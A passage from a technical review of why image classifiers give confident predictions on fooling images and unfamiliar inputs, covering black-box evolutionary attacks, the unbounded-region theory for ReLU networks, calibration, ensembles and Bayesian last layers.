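| ResNet-50 | Direct encoding | 79.51% | 96.44% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
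| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 92.41% | 99.68% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct encoding | 99.49% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 100% | 3.62% |

Direct encoding did poorly on AlexNet in 2015 because the search was too short. The original settings amount to 8,000 queries per class, and raising this to 50,000 increased the median confidence from 25.89% to 99.91%. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no fooling image exists.

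The images have 224 × 224 pixels, so 1.25% is about 630 pixels and 3.62% about 1,800. The rest of the picture is black. In 50,000 attempts, the search tries to change about 63% of the pixels at least once, so the small share of altered pixels is not just due to a lack of time. SPOOF does not minimise the number of altered pixels, and fewer might be enough. On the smaller MNIST images, it altered 21.08% of the pixels to reach a median of 99.68%.

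A class can count as "fooled" without reaching high confidence. With the original settings, direct encoding fooled 65.4% of AlexNet's classes at a median confidence of 25.89%, so success cannot have required a confidence above that median. The criterion is probably that the target class is the network's top prediction.

SPOOF also produced much lower confidence for some classes than the medians suggest. ResNet-50's mean confidence was only 79.53%, against a median of 98.02%, so the lower half of its classes must average about 60%. AlexNet's mean was lower still, at 75.42%. Only ViT-B/16 had a mean (99.41%) nearly equal to its median, so that model was nearly certain for almost every class.

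Gupta and colleagues call SPOOF the most efficient of the attacks. It used the least computing time at equal budgets. On ViT-B/16, for example, it took 1.65 hours, compared with 6.39 for direct encoding and 77.80 for CPPNs. It has no clear advantage in queries on that network. SPOOF needed 13,700 queries per class for a median of 95%, whereas direct encoding with the original settings reached 95.08% with 8,000. MAP-Elites can use one query for many classes because it compares each new image with the current best image for every class.

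SPOOF's results also depend on the starting image. A white background slowed the search a little, and random noise gave the weakest results, especially on ResNet-50. Gupta and colleagues stress that the search can still reach high confidence from noise.

These experiments show that valid, nearly empty images classified with very high confidence exist for most classes of three well-known networks, and that an attacker can find them without access to the weights. They don't measure how often a classifier would meet such an image by accident, because each image was selected from tens of thousands of attempts. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that ViT-B/16 is the easiest of the three to fool. But the experiments tested only one set of trained weights per network, and the networks differ in size and training as well as architecture, so this result isn't enough to show that transformers in general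 are more vulnerable. The ViT-B/16 result does show that such confident errors can occur without ReLUs, in a network that the theorem on unbounded regions doesn't cover.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues found that training their digit classifier to recognise fooling images as a separate class did not protect it against new ones. They added 6,000 evolved images as an eleventh class, trained a new network, evolved images against it, added 1,000 of those and repeated the cycle. The fifteenth network had a median confidence of 99.15% on newly evolved images, even though fooling images made up a quarter of its training set. The median fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but rose again each time.

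On ImageNet, the same defence worked much better. After AlexNet was retrained with 9,000 CPPN images as an extra class, its median confidence on newly evolved ones fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suggest that this is because CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. The extra class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary one, and without this imbalance the retraining did not prevent fooling. The retrained network also placed 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures in the extra class, so it had learned the style of the generator, which may not help against images made in another way.

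Goodfellow and colleagues found that training had a similarly narrow effect. They trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, but adding a single gradient step to the noise could still fool it.

Gupta and colleagues added a class to each of their three networks, with 10,000 fooling images for training, and retrained only the last layer. Both before and after retraining, CPPN attacks had the original budget of 2,000 queries per class and direct encoding had 50,000. SPOOF's budget rose from 50,000 before retraining to 150,000 after.

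| Classifier | Median confidence, CPPN | Median confidence, direct encoding | Median confidence, SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

SPOOF had three times as many queries after retraining, so its column doesn't show that retraining made the networks easier to fool. Even with the extra queries, the share of ResNet-50's classes that SPOOF fooled fell slightly, from 96.04% to 94.15%. Gupta and colleagues report that retraining delays the attack without preventing it. In their abstract, they understate the tripling of queries by calling it a slight increase.

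Gupta and colleagues' broader conclusion, that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, is too broad for their experiment to support. They froze the earlier layers, so the network computes the same features as before, and the extra class adds only a single linear score based on those features. That score has to exceed the target class's score on fooling images whose features resemble those of a thousand different classes. When Nguyen and colleagues trained every layer of AlexNet, the CPPN median fell by more than 76 percentage points, compared with about 7 when Gupta and colleagues retrained the last layer. The two experiments used similar attacks and similar numbers of fooling images, so much of the difference probably comes from how many layers the researchers retrained.

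ResNet-50 under direct encoding is the exception. Its median fell to 2.60%, and the share of classes fooled fell from 96.44% to 35.40%. The network's features may already separate dense noise from photographs well enough for one linear score to reject the noise. But neither this low median nor the 11.7% on the fully retrained AlexNet proves that the network is safe from such images. Both attacks had the same budget as before, and a longer search had already raised direct encoding's 25.89% on the original AlexNet to 99.91%.

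## Whether unbounded regions explain confident errors on images

The attacks that search among valid images find confident errors without using linear regions. Ponomarchuk and colleagues nevertheless write, in the introduction to their 2022 report, that concrete examples show how to use unbounded regions to produce fooling images or out-of-distribution images that a network misclassifies. They cite five works, but none of them locates a linear region or checks whether one is unbounded.

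### The works cited for the claim

Three of the works need only a short description:

- Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, study overconfidence on a network's own task, so their evidence does not concern unfamiliar images.
- Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, propose a way to detect out-of-distribution images without using any such images in training. They aim to recognise these images, not to produce them.
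- Nguyen and colleagues (2014) produced fooling images by evolution and gradient ascent, and neither method needs to know where one region ends and another begins.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested three classifiers on out-of-distribution images. They tested their digit classifier on printed and handwritten characters, grey photographs and noise, and two classifiers of small colour photographs on noise and pictures of scenes such as rooms and landscapes.

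| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 87% | 95% |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
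| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 56% | 91% |

These averages are close to the confidence the same classifiers had in their ordinary mistakes, which was 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. So part of the problem is not specific to unfamiliar images. More importantly for the 2022 claim, all three classifiers used GELU, so they have no linear regions.

In the fifth work, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 35,126 photographs of the retina to detect damage caused by diabetes. The networks used ReLU and leaky ReLU units, so the theorem on far-away confidence is at least relevant to them. To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran each image through the network many times, switching off a random selection of units each time, and recorded how much the predictions varied. Each selection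 gives a different network with its own linear regions, but the method does not identify these regions.

Leibig and colleagues also tested the networks on Messidor, a collection of 1,200 retinal photographs that they had not used in training. The area under the curve (here, the probability that a diseased eye gets a higher score than a healthy one) was 0.936 for mild or worse disease, compared with 0.889 on test images from the original source. When they set aside the 20% of Messidor images with the most uncertain predictions, the area for Messidor rose to 0.956. This is a mild test, since both collections show retinas, but uncertainty did remain informative on a new source. They report that their uncertainty measure's response to less familiar images depends on the task.

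The 2022 claim may have developed from a weaker one. Hein and colleagues cite four of the same five works in their introduction, but only as reports of high confidence far from the training data or, for Guo and colleagues, on the original task. They do not mention unbounded regions there. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) likewise cites Nguyen and colleagues for high confidence on unrecognisable inputs and Hendrycks and Gimpel for high confidence on irrelevant ones.

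Ponomarchuk and colleagues also overstate the theorem when they write that ReLU classifiers make overconfident predictions in all unbounded regions. In the example network with seven regions, confidence stays at 50% throughout one of the unbounded regions. Even in regions where confidence approaches 100%, it may be low at points inside the pixel box. In their outlook, they are more cautious and leave open whether unbounded regions are related to adversarial examples.

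### The explanation in four premises

To explain a confident error on a particular image by far-away overconfidence, we need four premises:

1. The network is piecewise linear.
2. The image lies in an unbounded linear region.
3. The image lies far enough along a direction in which one logit pulls away from the others.
4. The pixel box is large enough to contain that distance.

We can check from the architecture whether a network is piecewise linear, but none of the studies discussed so far has tested whether fooling images lie in unbounded regions of pixel space. Gaines and Bi came closest, but they examined training examples instead of fooling images, in a space of only 5 or 10 features. The boundedness test could answer the question for a small digit classifier. Finding fooling images in unbounded regions would do little by itself to explain the confident errors, though, because correctly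 classified images may lie in unbounded regions too.

When Hein and colleagues scaled noise images away from black, the typical image left the pixel box before confidence reached 99.9%. Their experiment did not test rays in other directions, such as those starting from a training image, which might reach high confidence within the box.

Unbounded regions can't explain confident errors on valid images, because a small change to the network bounds the regions containing those images without removing the errors. The change is a new first layer that replaces each pixel value x with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Values between 0 and 1 stay the same, negative values become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The result is still a ReLU network, and it gives every valid image the same label and confidence as before, so every valid fooling image still fools it. But the new units switch at 0 and 1 for each pixel,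 so every region with any volume inside the pixel box is now bounded.

For MNIST, the new layer takes 1,568 extra units. In the example network, the highest confidence on a valid input is 88.1% with or without the layer. Without it, confidence approaches 100% as the point (0.6, 0.2) is scaled up without limit. With it, the network treats every sufficiently large multiple of the point as (1, 1), where confidence is 50%. The layer therefore changes the network's behaviour at infinity but corrects no errors on valid images.

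The unboundedness of a region therefore doesn't cause errors on valid images in that region. It may still occur alongside the cause, since training that makes the logits steep inside the box of valid pixel values can also leave them steep outside it.

The explanation is more plausible for inputs without fixed limits. Ulmer and Cinà offer it as a theoretical account of why uncertainty estimates fail to detect unfamiliar patients in tabular medical data, where laboratory values, unlike pixel values, have no fixed maximum. But they allow that detection may partly succeed locally, which is where all valid images are.

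### Confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images

If distance from the training data were enough to produce high confidence, a ReLU network would be nearly certain about any image very different from its training images. Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of four normally trained ReLU networks on smoothed noise and several unrelated datasets, with all images inside the pixel box.

| Training data | Own test images | Noise | Other datasets |
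|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | Grey CIFAR-10 photographs 49.2%, clothing 65.4%, handwritten letters 82.1% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | Classrooms 72.2%, ImageNet 72.5%, CIFAR-100 73.0%, CIFAR-10 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | Classrooms 73.8%, ImageNet 75.7%, CIFAR-100 76.4%, SVHN 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | ImageNet 53.1%, CIFAR-10 56.0%, SVHN 57.0%, classrooms 59.2% |

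The MNIST network was most confident about letters, which look the most like digits, and least confident about photographs and noise. This is the opposite of the order expected if confidence grew with distance from the training images. Some of the network's confidence in letters is reasonable, because a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1. The CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, was more confident about noise and house numbers than about photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble its training images more closely. The SVHN network was almost equally confident about all five kinds of unfamiliar image, with averages within 1.2 percentage points of one another.

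All four networks are piecewise linear, so the differences must come from what each has learned. The MNIST network's confidence on grey photographs averaged 49.2% but was as high as 99.60% on individual photographs. Hein and colleagues trained all the networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights known to reduce overconfidence, so networks trained without it might have higher averages.

### Confident errors without unbounded regions

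Unbounded linear regions aren't necessary for confident errors either. The vision transformer that Gupta and colleagues attacked has no linear regions, and it was the easiest of their three networks to fool. Hendrycks and Gimpel's GELU networks also have none, and their digit classifier had an average confidence of 87% on grey CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 49.2% for the ReLU digit classifier trained by Hein and colleagues on the same kind of images. This comparison shows that a piecewise linear network isn't always the more confident one, but not that GELU increases confidence, because the networks differ in other ways (the GELU network is fully connected, while the ReLU network is convolutional).

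Confident errors may have different causes in different architectures, but even in a ReLU network, a bounded region can contain inputs with near-certain predictions. In the example network, the point (0.9, 0.05) lies inside the bounded triangle and has 84.6% confidence. Multiplying the output weights by ten raises the confidence above 99.9999% without changing the triangle.

### Steep slopes inside the pixel box

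A simpler explanation, similar to the one Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, is linear extrapolation within the box of valid pixel values. A logit only has to keep rising over a moderate distance, across region borders if necessary, and no region has to extend to infinity.

If p is the probability of the predicted class, its log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)]. With ten classes, going from the minimum confidence of 10% to 99.9% raises the log-odds by 9.10. The longest diagonal of the MNIST box is 28, so an average slope of 0.33 per unit of distance is enough along it. With a thousand classes and colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, the log-odds must rise by 13.81, but the diagonal is 388, so the required average slope is only 0.036.

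The adversarial noise made by Hein and colleagues indicates that real networks have slopes at least this steep in some directions. Their search could change each pixel by at most 0.3, so it moved an MNIST image a distance of at most 8.4. Raising an image's confidence from the average starting value of 46.3% to 99.95% increases the log-odds by about 7.7, which requires an average slope of at least 0.92 over that distance. At that slope, going from minimum confidence to 99.9% takes a distance of about 10, roughly a third of the diagonal. But the search chose its direction to maximise confidence, so a typical direction may be much flatter.

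This account explains why a search can succeed within a limited space, but not which unfamiliar images will produce high confidence when no one has searched for them. To predict those, we need to know which patterns the network has learned to respond to.

### Classes without outer limits

Kardan and Stanley attribute fooling to overgeneralisation, their name for learning borders between classes without limiting how far each class extends. Their simplest example is a classifier that distinguishes apples from watermelons by weight. If the training apples weigh 0.2 and 0.25 kg and the watermelons 5.25 and 7.3 kg, the natural border is at 2.75 kg. The classifier then labels a 50 kg fruit a watermelon, with higher confidence than it assigns to a real watermelon.

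This one-dimensional example is also a case of extrapolation in an unbounded region. The two explanations overlap, but overgeneralisation is broader because it can also occur between or inside groups of training examples. Kardan and Stanley demonstrated this with training points on two concentric circles, one for each class. A shallow network and a deep network both gave the empty area inside the smaller circle high scores for the inner class. Every point in that area is within the circle's radius of the training data, so the error doesn't depend on being far from the data.

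They also tested fooling on MNIST, using a second network as the image generator. They counted an attempt as successful if the classifier's confidence exceeded 99%. The generator fooled a conventional convolutional network in all 200 attempts, after fewer than 13 updates on average. The convolutional network also confidently classified unmodified random noise as an 8 more than 60% of the time.

Overgeneralisation describes the pattern of errors well, but it predicts too much confidence if we take it to mean that confidence is high everywhere except near a border between classes. The MNIST network trained by Hein and colleagues had an average confidence below 50% on both noise and grey photographs. Either most of these images happen to lie near borders, or something in the network moves them there.

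### Weak responses to unfamiliar images

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) argues for the second possibility. It starts by noting that researchers often say softmax confidence can't recognise unfamiliar inputs, yet this confidence detects them with an AUROC of 75% to 99% on standard image benchmarks. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

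Their explanation concerns the features in the last hidden layer, which form a vector z. Apart from a bias that is usually small, the logit of class k is the product of the length of z, the length of that class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to the pattern it has learned. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns, or combines them in unusual ways, so z tends to be shorter and less aligned with any class's weight vector. Both changes tend to lower confidence.

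Pearce and colleagues summarise this in a formula. Suppose that the K weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions, and that z makes equal angles with all of them except the closest. If r is the length of z and c is the cosine for the closest class, then

confidence = 1 / [1 + (K − 1)·exp(−r(c + 1/(K − 1)))]

With ten classes, the confidence is 99.96% when r = 10 and c = 0.9. It falls to 94.6% when r is halved to 5, and to 70.2% when c is also reduced to 0.5.

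In the formula, scaling an input without limit eventually makes r grow in proportion to the scale while z approaches a fixed direction, so confidence approaches 100%, as in the theorem. Replacing a digit with a photograph usually makes r smaller instead. "Far" can therefore describe two changes with opposite effects on confidence. Pearce and colleagues point out that magnifying an example is the most obvious way to make an outlier in a two-dimensional drawing, but a poor model of how images become unfamiliar.

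To test the role of the weight vectors directly, they trained a small convolutional network on three classes of digits, fixing the output weights in different arrangements, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar images. Accuracy on digits was about 99.5% with every arrangement, but only evenly spaced weights and freely trained weights gave a high AUROC. In larger trained networks, the weight vectors were close to evenly spaced, and z was usually shorter and less aligned for unfamiliar datasets.

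In another experiment, they reduced MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-or-white pixels, trained a network on them and tested it on 2^27 (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence in each class were noisy but had digit-like features. This fits the idea that the network acts as a filter for learned patterns. The sample is a tiny fraction of the 2^81 possible patterns, so it can't rule out unrecognisable patterns with higher confidence.

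Kang and colleagues later found that predictions move towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, which is consistent with this account. Shrinking features would have this effect, because the last layer's output approaches its biases as z approaches zero.

### Where softmax confidence fails as a detector

Pearce and colleagues also estimated why softmax confidence is an imperfect detector. They trained a residual network on each of five datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar images, and compared two detectors that use the same features. One measures the uncertainty of the softmax probabilities, and the other estimates how densely the training examples are packed around z. If the density detector does better, the unfamiliar features lie outside the clusters of training features but where softmax is still confident. They call this softmax extrapolation, and their estimate of it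 also includes cases where the training classes overlap. They attribute any remaining errors to feature overlap, meaning that familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same features.

| Training data | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, density | Loss from extrapolation and class overlap | Loss from feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 points | 1.5 points |
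| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 points | 6.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 points | 10.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 points | 17.5 points |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 points | 7.4 points |

(The published table gives 0.7 for feature overlap on CIFAR-10, but the density AUROC of 89.3% and the published average both imply 10.7.)

Pearce and colleagues conclude that feature overlap causes more of the errors than extrapolation. This is true on average, but the reverse is true for the two simplest datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, extrapolation and class overlap account for more than six times as much of the loss as feature overlap. The split also depends on the density estimate, because a poor one would shift errors from extrapolation to feature overlap. Extrapolation here means an unusual position in feature space, which doesn't show that an image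 lies in an unbounded region of pixel space.

With networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five other tasks, the softmax detector averaged 99.5% and the density detector 100.0%. Pre-training on a wide range of images may therefore give a network features that distinguish unfamiliar images more clearly. But the tasks were also different, so the gain doesn't come from pre-training alone.

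Pearce and colleagues excluded images designed to mislead, so these results don't cover fooling images. But their account suggests how such images might work. A search that maximises confidence should find patterns that produce long, well-aligned feature vectors, even though the whole image looks meaningless. The evolved "baseball" with red stitching is consistent with this.

### Measurements that could separate the explanations

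A small ReLU digit classifier would be enough for a direct comparison. Researchers could take correctly classified digits, unfamiliar photographs and fooling images, all inside the pixel box, and record the following for each image:

- whether its linear region is unbounded
- how the log-odds of its label change along the line from the nearest training image, with every region border marked
- how long its final feature vector is, how well it aligns with a class, and whether it falls within a cluster of training features

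If unbounded regions were equally common among correct and incorrect predictions, an image's region type would not help predict errors. Log-odds that rise steadily across many region borders would support linear extrapolation inside the box. If fooling images had features within the training clusters, feature overlap would be the better explanation. Long feature vectors outside those clusters would instead indicate extrapolation in feature space.

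An image's distance from the training data in pixel space may be correlated with the length of its feature vector, so the most informative test would compare pairs of images that match on one and differ on the other. If confidence rose with feature length when distance was equal, and hardly changed with distance when feature length was equal, the network's learned features would explain the errors better than distance in pixel space.

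## Calibration and uncertainty estimates far from the data

A classifier can pass every calibration test on familiar images and still assign very high confidence to meaningless ones. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy on average over some source of inputs, normally the test images, so it doesn't measure how the classifier behaves on other inputs.

If all training and test inputs of the example network with seven regions fall inside the bounded triangle, and the true share of class A at each point equals the network's probability for A, then the network is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence is 99.9% at 8.63 times the point (0.6, 0.2), but this doesn't affect the calibration error because no test input lies there.

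Adding a few unfamiliar images to the test set changes the measured calibration error little. If 1% of the images belong to none of the classes and the classifier labels all of them with 99.9% confidence, they add only about one percentage point to the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The Alzheimer's network that Hoffmann and Klein trained had a calibration error ten times that size on data from the same period as its training data.

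In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident on their own test images, unlike the networks of a decade earlier. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration deteriorated less when the test images differed from the training images. Large networks therefore need not be poorly calibrated. But every image in these tests belongs to one of the known classes, so good results on them don't extend to noise, which has no correct label.

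Newer evidence, including the Alzheimer's study, suggests that a change in the data can still ruin calibration. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) compared eight kinds of text classifier on English, Danish and Finnish, and found that more training data sometimes made their uncertainty estimates worse on unfamiliar text.

### Temperature scaling and rejection thresholds

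Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, chosen so that the probabilities fit held-out familiar data as well as possible. The predicted labels stay the same. In the example network, T = 2 halves the gap between the logits along the ray through (0.6, 0.2), so confidence reaches 99.9% at α = 17.3 instead of 8.63.

In general, if m is the winning class's margin in the network without biases, c its largest deficit in the intercepts and L the logarithm from the earlier bound, the sufficient scale becomes

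α = (T·L + c) / m

When c is zero, as in the example network, the scale is T times the original. In the hexagon network, c is 1.5, and T = 2 raises the scale from 10.51 to 19.14. The scale remains finite for every finite T.

The fitted T can also be less than 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) applied temperature scaling to a digit classifier, and its average confidence on test digits rose from 99.2% to 99.5%, which is possible only if T was typically below 1. Fitting T to familiar images also raised the classifier's average confidence on pictures of clothing, which it should have rejected, from 66.3% to 75.2%.

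A rejection threshold has the same weakness. Suppose a classifier rejects any input for which its confidence is below 99.9%. In the example, it accepts everything on the ray beyond α = 8.63. Raising the threshold to 99.9999% only moves this point to 17.3. Along almost every ray, all inputs far enough out pass any threshold below 100%, and a higher threshold also rejects more of the familiar images.

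Kristiadi and colleagues took a network that distinguishes two digits and tested it on uniform noise multiplied by 100. Its average confidence was 99.9% on digits and 100.0% on the noise, and the AUROC for separating the two by confidence was 0.2%. A confidence threshold low enough to accept most of the digits would therefore accept nearly all the noise.

With two classes, temperature scaling can't improve the AUROC, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. The published AUROC nevertheless rose from 0.2% to 45.1% for these digits, probably because of rounding. If T is below 1, many confidences come so close to 1 that the computer stores them as exactly 1, and the resulting ties move the AUROC towards 50%. In the two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, temperature scaling left the AUROC unchanged, as expected.

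### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, typically trained from different random starting weights. The hope is that the networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Ulmer and Cinà studied four measures of uncertainty for such a group:

- **Maximum probability** is the largest of the averaged class probabilities.
- **Predictive entropy** is −Σ p_k ln p_k, computed from the averaged probabilities. It is zero when one class has 100% and highest when all classes are equally likely.
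- **Class variance** measures how much each class's probability varies between networks, averaged over the classes.
- **Mutual information** is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks. It removes the uncertainty that each network has on its own and leaves their disagreement.

They prove that all four measures approach fixed values when one input feature grows without limit. Ulmer repeats the theorem in his thesis and corrects the paper's description of entropy, which had the highest and lowest cases reversed.

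The theorem assumes that, for each network, the matrix of slopes V contains no zeros in the region where the ray ends up. Every logit then tends to plus or minus infinity. According to the proof, softmax levels off, so the gradients of the probabilities with respect to the input tend to zero. The gradients of the averaged probabilities and of the four measures therefore tend to zero too.

This step needs a stronger assumption. In the example network, none of the final slopes is zero as x1 becomes more negative, but confidence stays at a level that depends on x2. Raising x2 from 0.2 to 0.3 raises confidence from 59.9% to 64.6% at any distance, so the gradient doesn't vanish.

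The conclusion about fixed values still holds, and it doesn't need the assumption about zeros. In each network's final region, the probability of the class whose logit has the largest slope approaches 1. If several classes tie for the largest slope, they share the probability in the limit, in proportions that depend on their intercepts. Each network's probabilities therefore converge, and so does any continuous function of them, including all four measures.

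In the limit far from the data, each network assigns 100% to one class unless there is a tie, so the ensemble's prediction is a vote. If three of five networks choose A and two choose B, the maximum probability is 60%. Predictive entropy and mutual information are both 0.67 nats, because each network's own entropy is zero. If all five agree, the maximum probability is 100%, and predictive entropy and mutual information are both zero.

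An ensemble of the seven-region network and the hexagon network shows both outcomes.

| Scale α | Average probability of A along (0.6, 0.2) | Average probability of B along (0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 95.3% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 100.0% |

In the first direction, the two networks eventually predict different classes, so the ensemble is as uncertain as possible. In the second, both predict B. Once every network's prediction has settled on one class, moving farther away does not increase the disagreement.

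Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these models can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs because they extend their certainty from seen to unseen data. The convergence of uncertainty scores far from the training data doesn't prove this on its own, since a fixed score would still identify unfamiliar inputs if it indicated more uncertainty than the scores on the training data. Ulmer and Cinà accept that detection could succeed in theory when the networks are diverse, but point to experiments in which it often failed.

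They illustrated the theorem on their crescent-shaped data. A single network, an ordinary ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout (the method Leibig and colleagues used on retinal photographs) all had large open areas of constant certainty. These areas were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the networks to differ. The plots are a visual demonstration in two dimensions and don't measure how many unfamiliar points each method would detect.

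A measure based on the logits themselves doesn't solve the problem in ReLU networks either. Ulmer suggests that the Dempster–Shafer measure, K / (K + Σ exp(f_k)), might avoid the saturation of softmax, but it tends to zero, meaning certainty, whenever any logit grows without limit. In the example region where both logits grow together, it would therefore indicate certainty even though softmax confidence stays at 50%.

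Ulmer does not extend the convergence proof to transformers. Attention makes it harder to argue that the logits rise or fall steadily, and a text enters the model as a sequence of vectors, so there is no single feature to scale.

### A Gaussian distribution over the last layer

A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages the predictions over all possible weights. Of the versions that Kristiadi and colleagues study, the one that needs the least computation gives only the output weights a distribution. It uses the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian around the trained output weights without retraining the network. The variance is small in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit to the training data, and larger elsewhere.

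With two classes, the effect on far-away confidence follows in four steps:

1. Only the difference f between the two logits matters. It equals w·φ, where φ is the vector of outputs from the last hidden layer and w is a vector of weights. If w has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then f is Gaussian with mean μ·φ and variance φᵀΣφ.
2. The hidden layers form a ReLU network themselves. Far along a ray, φ therefore equals αu plus a constant vector, for some fixed u. The mean of f then grows like α(μ·u) and its variance like α²(uᵀΣu).
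3. The averaged probability is approximately σ(z), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and z = mean / √(1 + (π/8) × variance).
4. The mean and the square root of the variance both grow in proportion to α, so α cancels and z tends to (μ·u) / √((π/8) uᵀΣu).

This limit is finite, so confidence approaches a value below 100%. In this approximation, z has the same sign as the mean, so the method doesn't change any labels.

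In the example network, φ is (h1, h2, h3) and the output weights for A minus B are (2, −2, 0). If the three weights are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, then along (0.6, 0.2) the output for A minus B has mean 0.8α and variance 0.4α². The limit of z is 2.02, which corresponds to 88.3% confidence. Kristiadi and colleagues also prove an upper bound on confidence that covers all directions, which is 98.9% for this network.

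The limit depends heavily on the assumed uncertainty in the weights. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the limit is 99.9999998%, and confidence passes 99.9% at α = 9.2, barely later than in the ordinary network. Knowing only that the limit is below 100% therefore guarantees little.

We can also calculate the limit without the approximation in step 3. At a very large scale, almost every draw of the weights gives a probability close to 0 or 1. The Bayesian last layer then behaves like an ensemble with infinitely many votes, and its average probability is the share of draws that favour A. With a standard deviation of 1, this share is 89.7%, close to the approximate 88.3%.

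Kristiadi and colleagues prove their result only for two classes and consider the extension to more classes difficult. Counting how often each class wins across random draws of the weights still gives the basic result for more classes. If the weights have some uncertainty in every direction and φ keeps growing, each class wins a positive, though possibly tiny, share of the draws, so no class can reach 100% confidence.

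### Results on scaled noise

For the two-class experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues chose the two most easily confused classes in each dataset. The table gives average confidence on the networks' own test images and on 2,000 images of uniform noise whose pixel values were multiplied by 100.

| Training data | Test images, ordinary | Test images, Bayesian | Noise, ordinary | Noise, temperature scaling | Noise, Bayesian |
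|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 95.9% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

The Bayesian networks had an AUROC of at least 93.6% on all four datasets. They were less confident on noise, but their confidence on real test images also fell, by about 19 to 28 percentage points. An average confidence of 79.4% is far too low for a network that identifies nearly all of its two digits correctly.

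The prior variance, which is the variance assumed for the weights before training, controls this trade-off. A larger value lowers confidence on both familiar and distant inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it by rewarding a good fit on familiar validation images and uncertainty on unscaled noise, so the method used some information about what unfamiliar inputs might look like.

They then tested networks with all the original classes on noise multiplied by 2,000. Besides the last-layer method, they tried two methods that give every weight in the network a distribution. The diagonal version treats the weights as independent, and the Kronecker version allows some correlation between them.

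| Training data | Ordinary network | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 37.1% |

In the first row, the digit classifier with the last-layer method still had 99.9% confidence on noise, with an AUROC of 9.6%. This contradicts Kristiadi and colleagues' statement that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data. The result shows how weak the guarantee can be in practice, because the limit on confidence may be below 100% but too close to it to be useful.

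On CIFAR-10, by contrast, 17.4% is almost as low as the experiment could measure. The researchers averaged over 100 random draws of the weights. Even if each draw were equally likely to predict any of the ten classes, the most frequent class would be predicted in about 15% of the draws on average.

The last-layer method is also fast. It took 4.3 seconds to make predictions for the SVHN test set, compared with 2.7 seconds for the ordinary network and 392.8 seconds for the Kronecker method.

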